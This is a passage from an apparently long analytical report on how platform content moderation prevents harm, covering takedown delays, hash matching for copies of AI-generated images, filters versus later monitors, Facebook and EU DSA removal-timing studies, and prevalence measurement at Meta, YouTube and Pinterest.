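For #climatescam, the reduction is 0.75 − 0.648, or about 10%, down from 29%. For #americafirst, it is 0.44 − 0.355, or about 9%, down from 13%. The more contagious topic loses nearly all of its advantage, which came from cutting later generations. If an evaluator counts only offspring, #americafirst has the larger reduction, at 19.4% compared with 13.6% for #climatescam.

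Most platforms will fall between the two extremes. The next table assumes the platform always removes the original after 24 hours and removes some share of the offspring, each 24 hours after its own publication. These figures are also new calculations from the published parameters.

| Share of offspring also removed | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 21% | 11% |
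| 90% | 28% | 13% |
| All | 29% | 13% |

For #climatescam, removing half of the offspring recovers more than half of the lost benefit, and raising the share removed from 90% to 100% adds very little. A platform needs to detect some offspring, but not all of them, for late removal to be worthwhile.

The assumption is realistic for plain reposts on a service like X. These reposts only point to the original, so they normally disappear with it. The assumption is much less realistic for screenshots, re-uploaded copies, and new posts that repeat the same claim.

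Other models make a similar assumption. Truong and colleagues simulated illegal posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts based on Twitter data. When the simulated platform removed a message, it vanished from every user's feed. With an average delay of one day, removal reduced views of illegal content by about 60%. That is a much larger reduction than the 29% and 13% for the two hashtags, partly because Truong's team used random delays, so the platform removed many posts in much less than a day. But people in the simulation could not save a message and post it again as a new one, so the 60% is probably too high for content that people often copy.

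### Copies of AI-generated images

People can easily copy an AI-generated image or video because it is an ordinary file. If other users download the fake picture of the former colleague and upload it again, each upload is a new item with its own delay before the monitor acts, and removing the first upload does not remove the others.

With hash matching, the first removal of a picture may still take 24 hours, but once the platform has stored the picture's hash, it can remove later copies immediately. If matching were perfect, the result would be at least as good as the 29% calculated for #climatescam, because the platform would no longer take 24 hours to remove each copy. The 29% is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that fake pictures spread like posts about climate change.

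Matching does not catch every copy, however. An exact hash changes when someone alters even one pixel, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which represent what an image looks like. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey of these methods, explains that these methods still have to recognize edited or cropped files, which makes matching harder. A platform's database also does not stop copies on other services unless the companies share their hashes.

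In the US, the Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request, according to Military Consumer, a US government website for service members. Platforms must also remove known identical copies. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide to the act by the law firm Orrick, notes that platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find these copies, but that the meaning of the phrase is unclear. A platform that deletes exact duplicates but leaves cropped versions online might comply with the law and still achieve little more than if it had removed only the original.

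The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, encourages platforms to go further. Its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* asks them to consider hashing removed images to keep them from reappearing, and to share the hashes with StopNCII.org for images of adults and with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for images of minors. Sharing hashes would reduce the delay on other services, but not the time before the first request. The 48-hour limit doesn't cover that time, which may be long if the victim doesn't know the picture exists.

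### Filters and late monitors compared

An output filter acts without delay on anything it catches, so it prevents the original and every copy. In the #climatescam example, stopping one original before publication prevents an average of four posts. Removing the original and each of its copies 24 hours after they are posted prevents an average of only 1.16.

Delay can outweigh a large difference in recall. Suppose a deployment monitor catches 90% of harmful posts, originals and copies alike, and removes each one after 24 hours. With the #climatescam parameters, it prevents about 27% of the harm. A filter with 30% recall would prevent slightly more, provided its misses are unrelated to how far the items would spread.

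The filter's weakness is that it usually gets only one chance at each file. If it passes the fake picture, it never checks the copies unless somebody uploads one to the same AI system for further editing. A platform's monitor gets a new chance with every upload, and a single catch could lead to the removal of all matching copies. These chances aren't independent, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on the same picture. If they were independent, a monitor with an 80% chance of catching each upload would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. The extra chances come mainly from altered versions, user reports and human reviewers, all of which take time.

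The two kinds of monitor therefore work best together, but they contribute very unequally. Suppose a filter with 95% recall runs before the deployment monitor that prevents 27% of the harm that reaches it. The filter leaves 5% of the harm, and the monitor prevents 27% of that, so H rises from 95% to about 96.3%. Raising the filter's recall by 1.3 percentage points would have the same effect. But if the filter's recall on some kind of content is only 50%, the same deployment monitor adds more than 13 points to H, and speeding it up becomes much more valuable. If it removed each post after one hour instead of 24, it would prevent about 45% of the harm that got past the filter.

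## What takedown-timing studies found

The delays discussed so far have mostly been assumed, usually at one hour or 24 hours. Researchers have also measured how long platforms take to remove content and estimated how much more engagement it would have received. In two studies of Facebook pages, removals prevented between 21% and 30% of the engagement that the removed posts would have received. Records that platforms file with the EU suggest much longer delays for illegal content, from an average of about six days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube.

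### Removed news posts on Facebook

Goldstein and colleagues reused data from their earlier study of misinformation. They had collected daily data on the posts of 2,551 US news publishers through CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that showed the likes, shares and comments on public posts. The period included the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. When the researchers checked the pages again that September, 10,811 of about 2 million posts had disappeared, and the daily data showed roughly when each one had disappeared.

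To estimate what a removal prevented, they needed a counterfactual, meaning the engagement the post would have received if it had stayed up. They built one from other posts on the same page:

1. For each page, they averaged the engagement of the surviving posts at each age. This gave the typical course of a post on that page.
2. They noted how old the removed post was when they last saw it, and how much engagement it had by then.
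3. They added up the engagement that the page's typical post receives after that age. This is the prevented engagement.
4. They divided the prevented engagement by the post's total potential, which is the prevented engagement plus what the post had already received.

They used separate curves for viral posts, defined as those with at least 14,600 engagements.

Suppose a page's typical post gets 80 engagements in its first 21 hours and 20 afterwards, and a removed post had 300 when the researchers last saw it at 21 hours. By this method, the removal prevented 20 of a potential 320 engagements, or 6%. If the post had instead kept getting 3.75 times as many engagements as the typical post, it would have received 75 more, and the removal would have prevented 20%. The method is therefore unsuitable for single posts, but these errors can largely cancel out over thousands of posts.

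The researchers tested this by pretending to remove 10,000 posts that had stayed up. Their predictions of total engagement were off by 3.2% overall for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones. Because the engagement before removal is known, all of the error is in the predicted remainder. An error of 3.2% of the total could move a prevention rate of 21% to about 18% or 24%. The test can't show whether posts that break the rules would have spread like the other posts on their page.

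In the three weeks before January 4, the median removed post was 21 hours old when the researchers last saw it, and removals prevented 21.2% of potential engagement, or about 260 engagements per removed post. On January 11, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the phrase "Stop the Steal". From the next day, 575 posts disappeared per day, up from 183, but nearly half were more than 30 hours old. Removing these older posts prevented only 0.60% of their potential engagement, or about 14 engagements per post.

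The 61 viral posts removed in the earlier period had drawn 44.8% of all engagement with removed posts. Facebook also seemed slower to remove them, at a median age of 24 hours. Goldstein and co-authors suggest that viral posts may be harder for Facebook to handle.

However, a post counts as viral only if it stays up long enough to collect 14,600 engagements. A post that Facebook removed within an hour could not qualify, even if it would otherwise have spread widely. This definition alone would make viral posts look slower to remove.

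Two other weaknesses bias the results in opposite directions. A post may have stayed up for as long as 24 hours after it was last seen, which makes removals look more effective than they were. But posts that appeared and vanished between two daily visits are missing, which makes removals look less effective because those posts were removed fastest. If posts face the same chance of removal every hour and last a day on average, a crawler that visits once a day misses 37% of them.

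The researchers also couldn't see who had removed a post. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, for example, told them that it deletes its own posts once a missing child has been found. But removal rates on Facebook changed sharply at 30 hours across many publishers, which suggests that the company was responsible for most of the removals. Deletions by creators can matter a great deal in other datasets. In *PoliTok-DE* (2025), a collection of German political videos from TikTok, 39.7% of the videos about the 2025 federal election were unavailable 16 months later, partly because their creators had withdrawn them.

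### Prevented dissemination in three languages

To calculate prevented dissemination, Edelson and colleagues replaced the page averages with a model's forecast for each post.

The researchers followed 17,504 news and entertainment pages from June 17 to August 1, 2023. According to Northeastern University, they checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian pages every two. Under the same assumptions as before, a crawler would miss about 12% of removed posts if it checked every six hours and 4% if it checked every two. Of 2.6 million posts, 16,158 (about 0.6%) disappeared. The removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement.

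This is somewhat higher than the earlier 21.2%, but the two studies differ in period, pages, method and crawl interval, so the gap doesn't show that Facebook became faster. Edelson said most of the removed posts were "a variety of spam", so the result may not reflect how Facebook handles threats or sexual images. The top 1% of posts drew 58% of engagement in English, 57% in Russian and 45% in Ukrainian, so the timing of a few removals can greatly affect the total.

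Edelson blames the mismatch between "a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation", rather than slow moderation in itself. A platform could reduce the mismatch by moderating faster or by recommending new posts more gradually. If it slowed its recommendations, removing a post after the same delay would prevent a larger share of its spread.

### Delays in the EU's records

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" when they moderate content in the EU, and the European Commission publishes these statements in its DSA Transparency Database. Each record includes the date of the content and the date of the decision, so anyone can calculate the delay. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analyzed 1.58 billion records that eight platforms filed for March to October 2024.

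Truong and colleagues used the records for all of 2024, but only those in which a platform had explicitly classified the content as illegal. They fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. The curve gives the share of content still online after t days as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay. The last column of the table is calculated from that curve.

| Platform | Records used | Average delay (τ) | Removed within one day |
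|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 15% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 3% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 1% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 0.7% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 0.3% |

The researchers call these averages optimistic, because the longest delays in the data are more common than the curve implies.

By contrast, TikTok reports that about 94% of its removals for breaking its Community Guidelines happen within 24 hours of posting, according to *PoliTok-DE*. Both figures could be right. TikTok filed 646 million records in the eight months that Tessa's team studied, and the table covers only 90,409 of them, fewer than one in 7,000. Platforms classify more than 99% of what they moderate as a breach of their own terms, which spares them a legal assessment. The few items they label illegal may well be the ones that took the most work or that they learned of through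 a legal complaint.

YouTube ranks last mostly because of copyright violations, which make up 92% of its records and have an average delay of 276 days. For hate speech, the average delay is 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. YouTube's longest average delay is 2,362 days, for privacy violations, probably because people ask it to take down videos that are many years old. A sample chosen by removal date includes such removals of old material, so it can't show how quickly a platform deals with new posts.

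### Faults in the database

The platforms write the records themselves, and some are implausible. Tessa and colleagues found that X reported a delay of zero for its decisions while describing 99% of them as purely manual. Truong's team left X out because of such patterns. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records with decisions dated before the content was published. These were about 0.1% of its records that day, but they could be a much larger share of the data after an evaluator filters it.

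Other records contradict what the same company has published elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. Records can also arrive late or not at all. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that Pinterest submitted nothing for 16 days in October 2025.

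Even accurate records often contain little information about the harm. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), the format has 35 fields, but most submissions give no detail beyond a breach of the platform's terms. On average, platforms put about 41% of their decisions in a catch-all category called "scope of platform service". Truong and colleagues want platforms to add views, reshares and the time of detection or notification. Without an audience figure, an evaluator can calculate the delay from these records but not the remaining share.

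These faults limit what we can learn from the database about the European Parliament election of June 2024. Tessa and her co-authors compared the number of decisions and their delays before, between and after the June vote and the July election of the Commission's president. They found no meaningful change, although platforms had told regulators they were taking special measures. Either the platforms changed little, or they acted in ways that don't produce a record, such as limiting recommendations.

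LinkedIn was the exception. On September 11, it acted against a large batch of comments that it labeled as harmful to civic discourse or elections. Users had posted them in mid-July, about 45 days earlier. The batch caused one of the largest spikes in the number of decisions in the data, but most of the people who would read the comments had probably already read them.

### Simulating the effect of delay

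Because the database has no audience figures, Truong and colleagues estimated the effect of delay with their simulated network of about 10,000 accounts. At each time step, users post, reshare something from their feeds or do nothing, and every illegal post has the same chance of being removed. They set that chance to produce a given average delay, ran the simulation 70 times, and compared the results with those of 70 runs without removals.

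Removal cut the spread of illegal content by 95% to 100% on every measure when the average delay was below nine hours. With an average delay of one day, it cut both views and the number of users reached by about 60%. At 46 days, it no longer had a noticeable effect on the share of illegal content in users' feeds. By this standard, the delays fitted for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are too long for removal to make any difference, while those for TikTok and Facebook are short enough for it to help somewhat.

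The nine-hour result is hard to reconcile with the Facebook data. Edelson's team found that the median post gets half of its engagement within three hours. If removals follow the simulation's pattern and take nine hours on average, 28% of posts are removed within those three hours and 72% later. Even if every early removal prevented all of a post's engagement and every later one prevented the remaining half, the total prevented would be only 64% of engagement. Removal can prevent more when it cuts off long chains of reshares, but reaching 95% would still require content to spread much more slowly than typical Facebook posts.

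The simulation also leaves out recommendations from accounts that a user doesn't follow, which matter a great deal on TikTok. It assumes that illegal posts are as engaging as any others. The researchers note that if illegal posts are more engaging, the model understates the damage from delay. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti et al., 2026) describes checking this type of model against real data as a well-known challenge. The general pattern of a steep fall in benefit over the first days is more believable than the exact thresholds.

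### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Content | Measure of spread | Delay | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | US news pages on Facebook | Engagement | Median of 21 hours | 21% |
| Edelson and colleagues | News and entertainment pages on Facebook | Engagement | Varies by post | 24–30% |
| Truong and colleagues | Simulated illegal posts | Views and users reached | Average of 24 hours | About 60% |

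The first and third rows have similar delays but very different results, partly because of how the delays are distributed. When the simulated delay averages one day, half of the posts are removed within 17 hours and 22% within six, and these early removals prevent the most harm. A daily crawl of Facebook would miss many such early removals.

The studies also measure different things. Engagement data miss most people who see a post. Sandra González-Bailón, who studied how misinformation spread on Facebook, told the Annenberg School for Communication that "most users view but rarely produce or reshare content". If views and engagement arrive at the same pace, this doesn't bias estimates of the percentage of the audience that a removal kept from seeing the post. But if people keep arguing in the comments after most of the viewing is over, engagement data will overstate that percentage.

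How much a late removal prevents may depend mostly on the type of content. News goes out of date within days, so removing it late prevents little. A pirated film or an intimate picture can continue to get new viewers for months, so removing it after 30 days could still be worthwhile. None of these studies measured how quickly such material accumulates views.

### What studies of removals can't see

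Harm prevented (H) can be written as a product of two shares:

H = share of the total harm that lies in items the monitor acts on × share of that harm still to come when it acts

Prevented dissemination estimates only the second share, and only for posts removed after publication. Researchers never see what a platform blocks at upload. Goldstein and colleagues cite Facebook's claim that it deletes up to 90% of violations before anyone is likely to have seen them. Their removal figures also exclude violating posts that the platform never removes.

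Suppose two platforms each face 1,000 equally harmful posts, and each removes 60 of them after upload, when 21% of their audience is still to come. The first platform also blocks 900 posts at upload and never finds the other 40. The second blocks none at upload and never finds the other 940. A study of removals would report that each platform prevented 21% of the harm, but H is 91.3% for the first and 1.3% for the second.

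The posts that are never removed may also be the hardest to detect. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) tracked potentially harmful videos involving teenagers on Kwai and another Chinese short-video app. On Kwai, 38% of the earliest group of videos were still public after six months. Videos that openly showed teenagers smoking or harming themselves often disappeared within a month, while those that disguised their content were more likely to stay up.

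A better design starts from a sample of posts instead of a list of removals. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) labeled representative samples of tweets and then checked which had disappeared. This method captures the hateful posts that stayed up, but misses anything Twitter removed in the roughly ten minutes before collection. The delay before collection may be longer on other platforms. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that posts from newly created accounts can take up to four days to appear in Meta's research library, and most of their engagement is probably over by then.

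### Deadlines that start with a notice

Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to take down obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. Austria passed similar rules before the Digital Services Act dropped fixed limits of this kind. In the US, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report platforms that miss the Take It Down Act's 48-hour limit.

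These limits are counted from a notice or request, so their effect depends on how soon someone complains. On the Facebook pages that Edelson's team followed, posts typically received half of their engagement within three hours and 83.5% within 48. If a user reports such a post at three hours and the platform acts at once, it can prevent half of the engagement. If the platform takes another 48 hours, it can prevent less than 16.5%. If the first report arrives 48 hours after publication, even an instant response can prevent at most 16.5%.

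Platforms already seem to respond quickly to most notices. Truong and colleagues cite 2024 reports of a median response time under 24 hours, and 2022 German and Austrian reports in which platforms removed 80% of the content within 24 hours. They infer that much of the long delay recorded in the EU database comes before anyone detects or flags the content. A deployment monitor that finds content without waiting for a complaint can shorten that part of the delay, which a stricter deadline can't do.

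Short deadlines can also lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Whether a post is illegal can depend on its context and on the country, and a platform with little time may misjudge it. If the platform faces fines for acting late, its safest course is to remove anything doubtful. France's Constitutional Council struck down the Avia law's 24-hour deadline partly because platforms would have had to decide before a judge could rule.

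Truong and her co-authors recommend immediate removal only for obvious cases, with reduced visibility for the rest until someone has reviewed them. Suppose a user reports a post three hours after it goes up, and the review lasts until hour 48. By the Facebook figures, removing the post at hour 48 prevents 16.5% of its engagement, while removing it at hour three prevents 50%. If the platform demotes the post during the review, and this cuts engagement by 80% (an invented figure), demotion and later removal together prevent about 43%. If the post turns out to be lawful and stays up, it has lost about 27% of its engagement instead of half.

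The argument for a short deadline is stronger for intimate images. The main question is usually whether the person shown consented, and a request from that person is strong evidence that they did not. Platforms still need some time to check, since people can file false requests to get lawful pictures removed.

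## Prevalence reports: counting the views that got through

Studies that start from a list of removals leave out every harmful post that stayed up. Some platforms publish a figure that includes those posts, called prevalence, which is the share of all content views that go to violating content. They estimate it by sampling views instead of posts and checking whether the content viewed broke the rules. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

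### What the figure includes

Meta describes prevalence as a way of counting the violating views it failed to prevent. Facebook lists four ways these views happen: people see a post before anyone detects or reports it, people see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody ever detects or reports it. Late detection and slow review lower the remaining share (S), while wrong decisions and undetected posts are misses.

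Sampling views also avoids much of the trouble heavy tails cause. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view, so the few posts that draw most of the views are well represented.

Meta counts a view when content appears on someone's screen. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that supply more than 90% of views, but it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so a sexualized deepfake sent by direct message doesn't affect the prevalence figure.

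### The latest figures

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describes prevalence as steady in most areas during the first half of 2026, with these exceptions:

| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

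Meta attributes the fall in nudity to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to real-world events.

YouTube's version, the violative view rate, covers all violations of its rules except spam. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. In 2025, stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. These figures can't show whether YouTube is safer than Facebook, because the two companies have different rules and Meta reports each kind of violation separately.

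Meta's ranges are 95% confidence intervals that account only for random sampling error. For very rare violations, it publishes only an upper limit. If reviewers label 7,500 randomly chosen views and find no violations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that prevalence is below about 0.04%, so the true figure could be 0.03% or a thousandth of that.

Meta also sorts the figures by type of violation, so an AI-generated nude and a nude photograph count in the same category. An evaluator can't use these figures to score an image generator's filter unless Meta labels the sampled content by origin.

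### Why the proactive rate says less

Meta also reports content actioned, the number of items it acts on. Wei and colleagues point out that such counts can change for several reasons. If a platform removes more hate speech, users may be posting more of it, moderators may be acting on more of it, or the rules may have changed.

The proactive rate is the share of actioned items that the platform found and acted on before any user reported them. Posts that the platform never finds don't affect the rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* acknowledges this, and adds that the rate doesn't measure how many people saw an item before the company detected it. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Suppose a platform normally acts on 1 million items and finds 900,000 of them first, for a proactive rate of 90%. If it also catches all 10 million spam posts first,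 the rate rises to 99%, even though the platform's technology hasn't changed.

In 2021, the press reported, based on leaked documents, that Facebook's technology for finding hate speech was inadequate. Guy Rosen replied for the company in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that hate speech made up about 0.05% of views. He added that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but preferred prevalence because the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

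The next table shows, with invented numbers, how far the two measures can diverge.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts acted on | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Found before any user report | 97,000 | 97,000 | 97,000 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Views of those posts before removal | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Views of violating posts never removed | 4 million | 8 million | 8 million |
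| All violating views | 5 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| All views | 10 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Prevalence | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

In the second quarter, violating views double and the proactive rate stays the same. In the third, people watch far more harmless content, so prevalence returns to 0.05% although violating views are still double the first quarter's. Prevalence correctly shows that the average view has become safer, but the total harm hasn't fallen. An evaluator therefore also needs the total number of views. According to the NZ Herald, YouTube declined to disclose how many times people had watched problematic videos before it removed them. At a rate of 0.08%, every billion views include 800,000 violating ones.

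Readers can also mistake a share of items for a share of views. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported that automated flagging detected 94% of violating content and that YouTube removed 75% before it had ten views. The newspaper made the much stronger claim that computers detect 94% of problematic videos before anyone views them.

The proactive rate also changes when a company redefines it. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists two such changes. Since late 2022, Meta has not counted an item as proactive if users reported it before Meta acted on it, even if Meta's technology had detected it first. In 2023, Meta stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported, and the rate rose for several types of violation.

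### Is removal time a poor measure?

Alex Schultz, then Facebook's head of analytics, argued in *Hard Questions* (2018) against publishing how long platforms take to remove violating content. His example was that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than one seen 10 times in 30 minutes. Google (2021) used a similar example to defend the violative view rate.

Suppose both of Schultz's posts gain views at a steady pace until the platform removes them, after an average of 20 minutes. Removing the unpopular post immediately would lower the average to 5 minutes but prevent only 10 views. Removing the popular post after 5 minutes instead of 10 would lower the average only to 17.5 minutes but prevent 500,000 views. A platform that tried to lower its average removal time would work on the wrong post, so Schultz is right that the average is a poor score.

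Time still matters in the example, however, because five minutes made a difference of half a million views. That improvement would lower prevalence, but the same drop could occur if the platform had missed fewer posts or if users had posted fewer violations. To decide what to fix, the platform needs to know how many violating views came before a removal and how many went to posts that it never removed. If 8 million of 10 million violating views came before removals, faster action could prevent most of the harm, but if only 2 million did, better detection would matter more.

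Google publishes some of this information for YouTube. Since the third quarter of 2023, it has sorted removed videos into six groups by how many views they had before removal. The top group includes every video with more than 10,000 views, so a video with 11,000 views and one with 11 million are counted the same way. The figures also omit violating videos that are still up.

### How Pinterest estimates prevalence

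Violations are rare, so a platform that labels random views wastes most of its effort on harmless content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles this. Pinterest has run the system daily for more than a year. The target is:

prevalence = sum of (views × label) / sum of views

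The label is 1 if an item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and the sums cover every item that anyone saw that day. Since Pinterest can't label every item, it estimates the result in four steps.

1. **Weight the items.** Pinterest's safety models give each item a risk score. The item's weight is its views multiplied by this score, plus a small adjustment that gives even very low-scoring items some chance of selection.
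2. **Draw a sample.** An item's chance of selection is proportional to its weight, so the sample contains mostly popular and risky items.
3. **Label the sample.** A language model compares each item with the written policy and returns a verdict, a reason and a confidence level.
4. **Undo the weighting.** Each sampled item's views are divided by its chance of selection. Because the weight already includes views, they cancel, and each item counts in proportion to 1/score (ignoring the small adjustment).

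The table shows an invented day on which items have only two possible scores. Its bottom half shows a typical sample of 1,500.

| | Low-score items | High-score items |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Views | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Violating views | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Weight (views × score) | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Items drawn | 1,000 | 500 |
| Violating items drawn | 1 | 150 |
| What each drawn item counts for (1/score) | 100 | 2 |

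True prevalence is 4,000 out of 1,010,000 views, or 0.396%. The sampling favored risky items, so 151 of the 1,500 sampled items, or about 10%, violate the policy. Step 4 corrects for this by weighting the items. The violating items then total 1 × 100 + 150 × 2 = 400, and all items total 1,000 × 100 + 500 × 2 = 101,000. Dividing 400 by 101,000 gives 0.396%, which matches the true prevalence.

If the platform had sampled by views alone, it would have found only about six violating items. Using the scores cuts the estimate's typical error from about 41% of the true value to about 26%. On Pinterest itself, using the scores made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

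The estimate depends heavily on the one low-score violation, which supplies a quarter of it. If the sample had by chance included none, the estimate would be 0.30%, and with two it would be 0.50%. Relying more heavily on the scores makes the estimate more sensitive to such violations. In a simulation, Dobi and co-authors found that multiplying views by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with using views alone, but using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

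Poor scores make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, because step 4 corrects for whatever scores Pinterest used. Step 4 doesn't correct labeling errors, however. If a platform used its own monitor to label the sample, the monitor would mark the harmful content it had missed as harmless, and the prevalence estimate would be much too low. Pinterest therefore keeps the labeling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, although separate models can still miss the same harmful content.

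### Correcting for wrong labels

If the labeling model has recall r and false positive rate f, then:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The model correctly labels 0.09% of views as violating and wrongly labels another 0.0999%, so measured prevalence is about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Because almost all views are harmless, even this small false positive rate distorts the measurement much more than the 10% of violating views the model misses.

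Solving the equation for true prevalence gives a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the evaluator believed f was 0.05%, the result would be 0.16%. Human reviewers who checked the model on 1,000 harmless items would expect to find only one false positive, far too few to tell 0.05% from 0.1%.

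Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with human reviewers could be mistaken for a real trend. Dobi and colleagues note that the false positives are usually borderline material, so an inflated figure may still reflect a worse experience for users.

Changes in human labeling can also shift the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed increases in several categories largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave the same explanation for a rise in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. These ranges don't overlap, so a reader who relied on them alone would conclude that exposure had risen by about half.

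Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. The next enforcement report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook. Meta credits better enforcement, but some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring.

### What prevalence leaves out

Prevalence shows how much exposure remained, and harm prevented (H) also depends on how much the monitor avoided. If every violating view does equal harm:

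H = prevented views / (prevented views + violating views that still happened)

A prevalence of 0.05% on 10 billion views means people still saw violating content 5 million times. H is 50% if the monitor prevented another 5 million violating views and 99% if it prevented 495 million, but the published prevalence would be the same in both cases. To estimate the prevented views, an evaluator needs to forecast how many more views each blocked or removed item would have received, as in the work on prevented dissemination.

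For the same reason, prevalence can rise while a monitor improves. Suppose that, without moderation, a war would have raised the prevalence of violent content from 1.5% to 3%, and the published figure rose from 0.15% to 0.20%. H would have increased from 90% to 93%.

An experiment could measure the difference directly. Dobi and colleagues describe using prevalence in A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users. A platform could weaken a monitor for one group and see how much more violating content that group saw. Weakening a monitor for threats or intimate images would be hard to justify. The measured difference could also be too low, because posts that spread in one group can reach the other.

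Prevalence also leaves out severity. Schultz defined total impact as views multiplied by the impact of each view, but he said that Facebook could not compare the impact of different harms numerically and instead ranked them when deciding what to review first. For example, he said Facebook treats a nude picture that a man posts to take revenge on a former partner as more urgent than other nudity. If both kinds of picture fall in the same category, a view of either raises prevalence by the same amount.

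An average also doesn't show who saw the content. If 1,000 people view 200 items each and prevalence is 0.05%, there are 100 violating views. A hundred people could have one violating view each, or a single teenager searching for material about self-harm could have all 100. Pinterest can break down its sample by country, the age of the content and where on the service people saw it. Dobi and co-authors propose also measuring the share of daily users who see at least one violation, which would be 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

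Prevalence also depends on the rules in force. If a platform decides to allow a type of post that makes up 40% of its violating views, prevalence falls by 40% while people see the same posts. Meta relaxed its rules on hate speech in January 2025. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the company's first report after the change described prevalence as largely unchanged for most problem areas, though violent content and harassment increased on Facebook. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. Both sets of figures could be right, because Meta counts views of whatever its current rules prohibit, while the group counts comments by its own standard.

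Even the definition of a view can change. Since August 24, 2026, YouTube has counted a view from a video's first frame (YouTube, 2026). Suppose people watch 10,000 videos past the opening seconds, nine of them violating, and skip another 10,000, five of them violating. The violative view rate would be 0.09% under the old definition and 0.07% under the new one. An evaluator comparing figures from before and after that date should first check which definition Google used for the rate.

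### Working back to recall

Regulators who want recall may try to calculate it from prevalence, and Wei and colleagues explain how this can work. The platform counts its correct removals and labels a random sample of the items still visible. It uses the violating share of that sample to estimate how many violations it missed, then calculates recall from that estimate and the number of correct removals.

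They tested this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed about 33,000 toxic comments and missed roughly 67,000, which made up 4.1% of the comments that remained. Its recall, the share of toxic comments it removed, was therefore 33%, even though it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly. If reviewers had estimated the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, they could have placed recall between about 29% and 38%.

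This method requires the share of visible items that violate the rules, but Meta and YouTube publish the share of views that go to violating items, which can't be used in its place. Suppose a platform correctly removes 9,000 posts and its prevalence figure implies 1 million violating views. Recall is 99.99% if all those views went to one viral post, but about 8% if they were spread across 100,000 posts with ten views each.

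The method also requires an estimate of how many removals were correct. Wei and his co-authors applied it to personal attacks on Reddit, but they couldn't see the removed comments, so they assumed that every one was a personal attack. This gives an upper limit on recall:

| Forum | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.77% | 10% |
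| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 84% |

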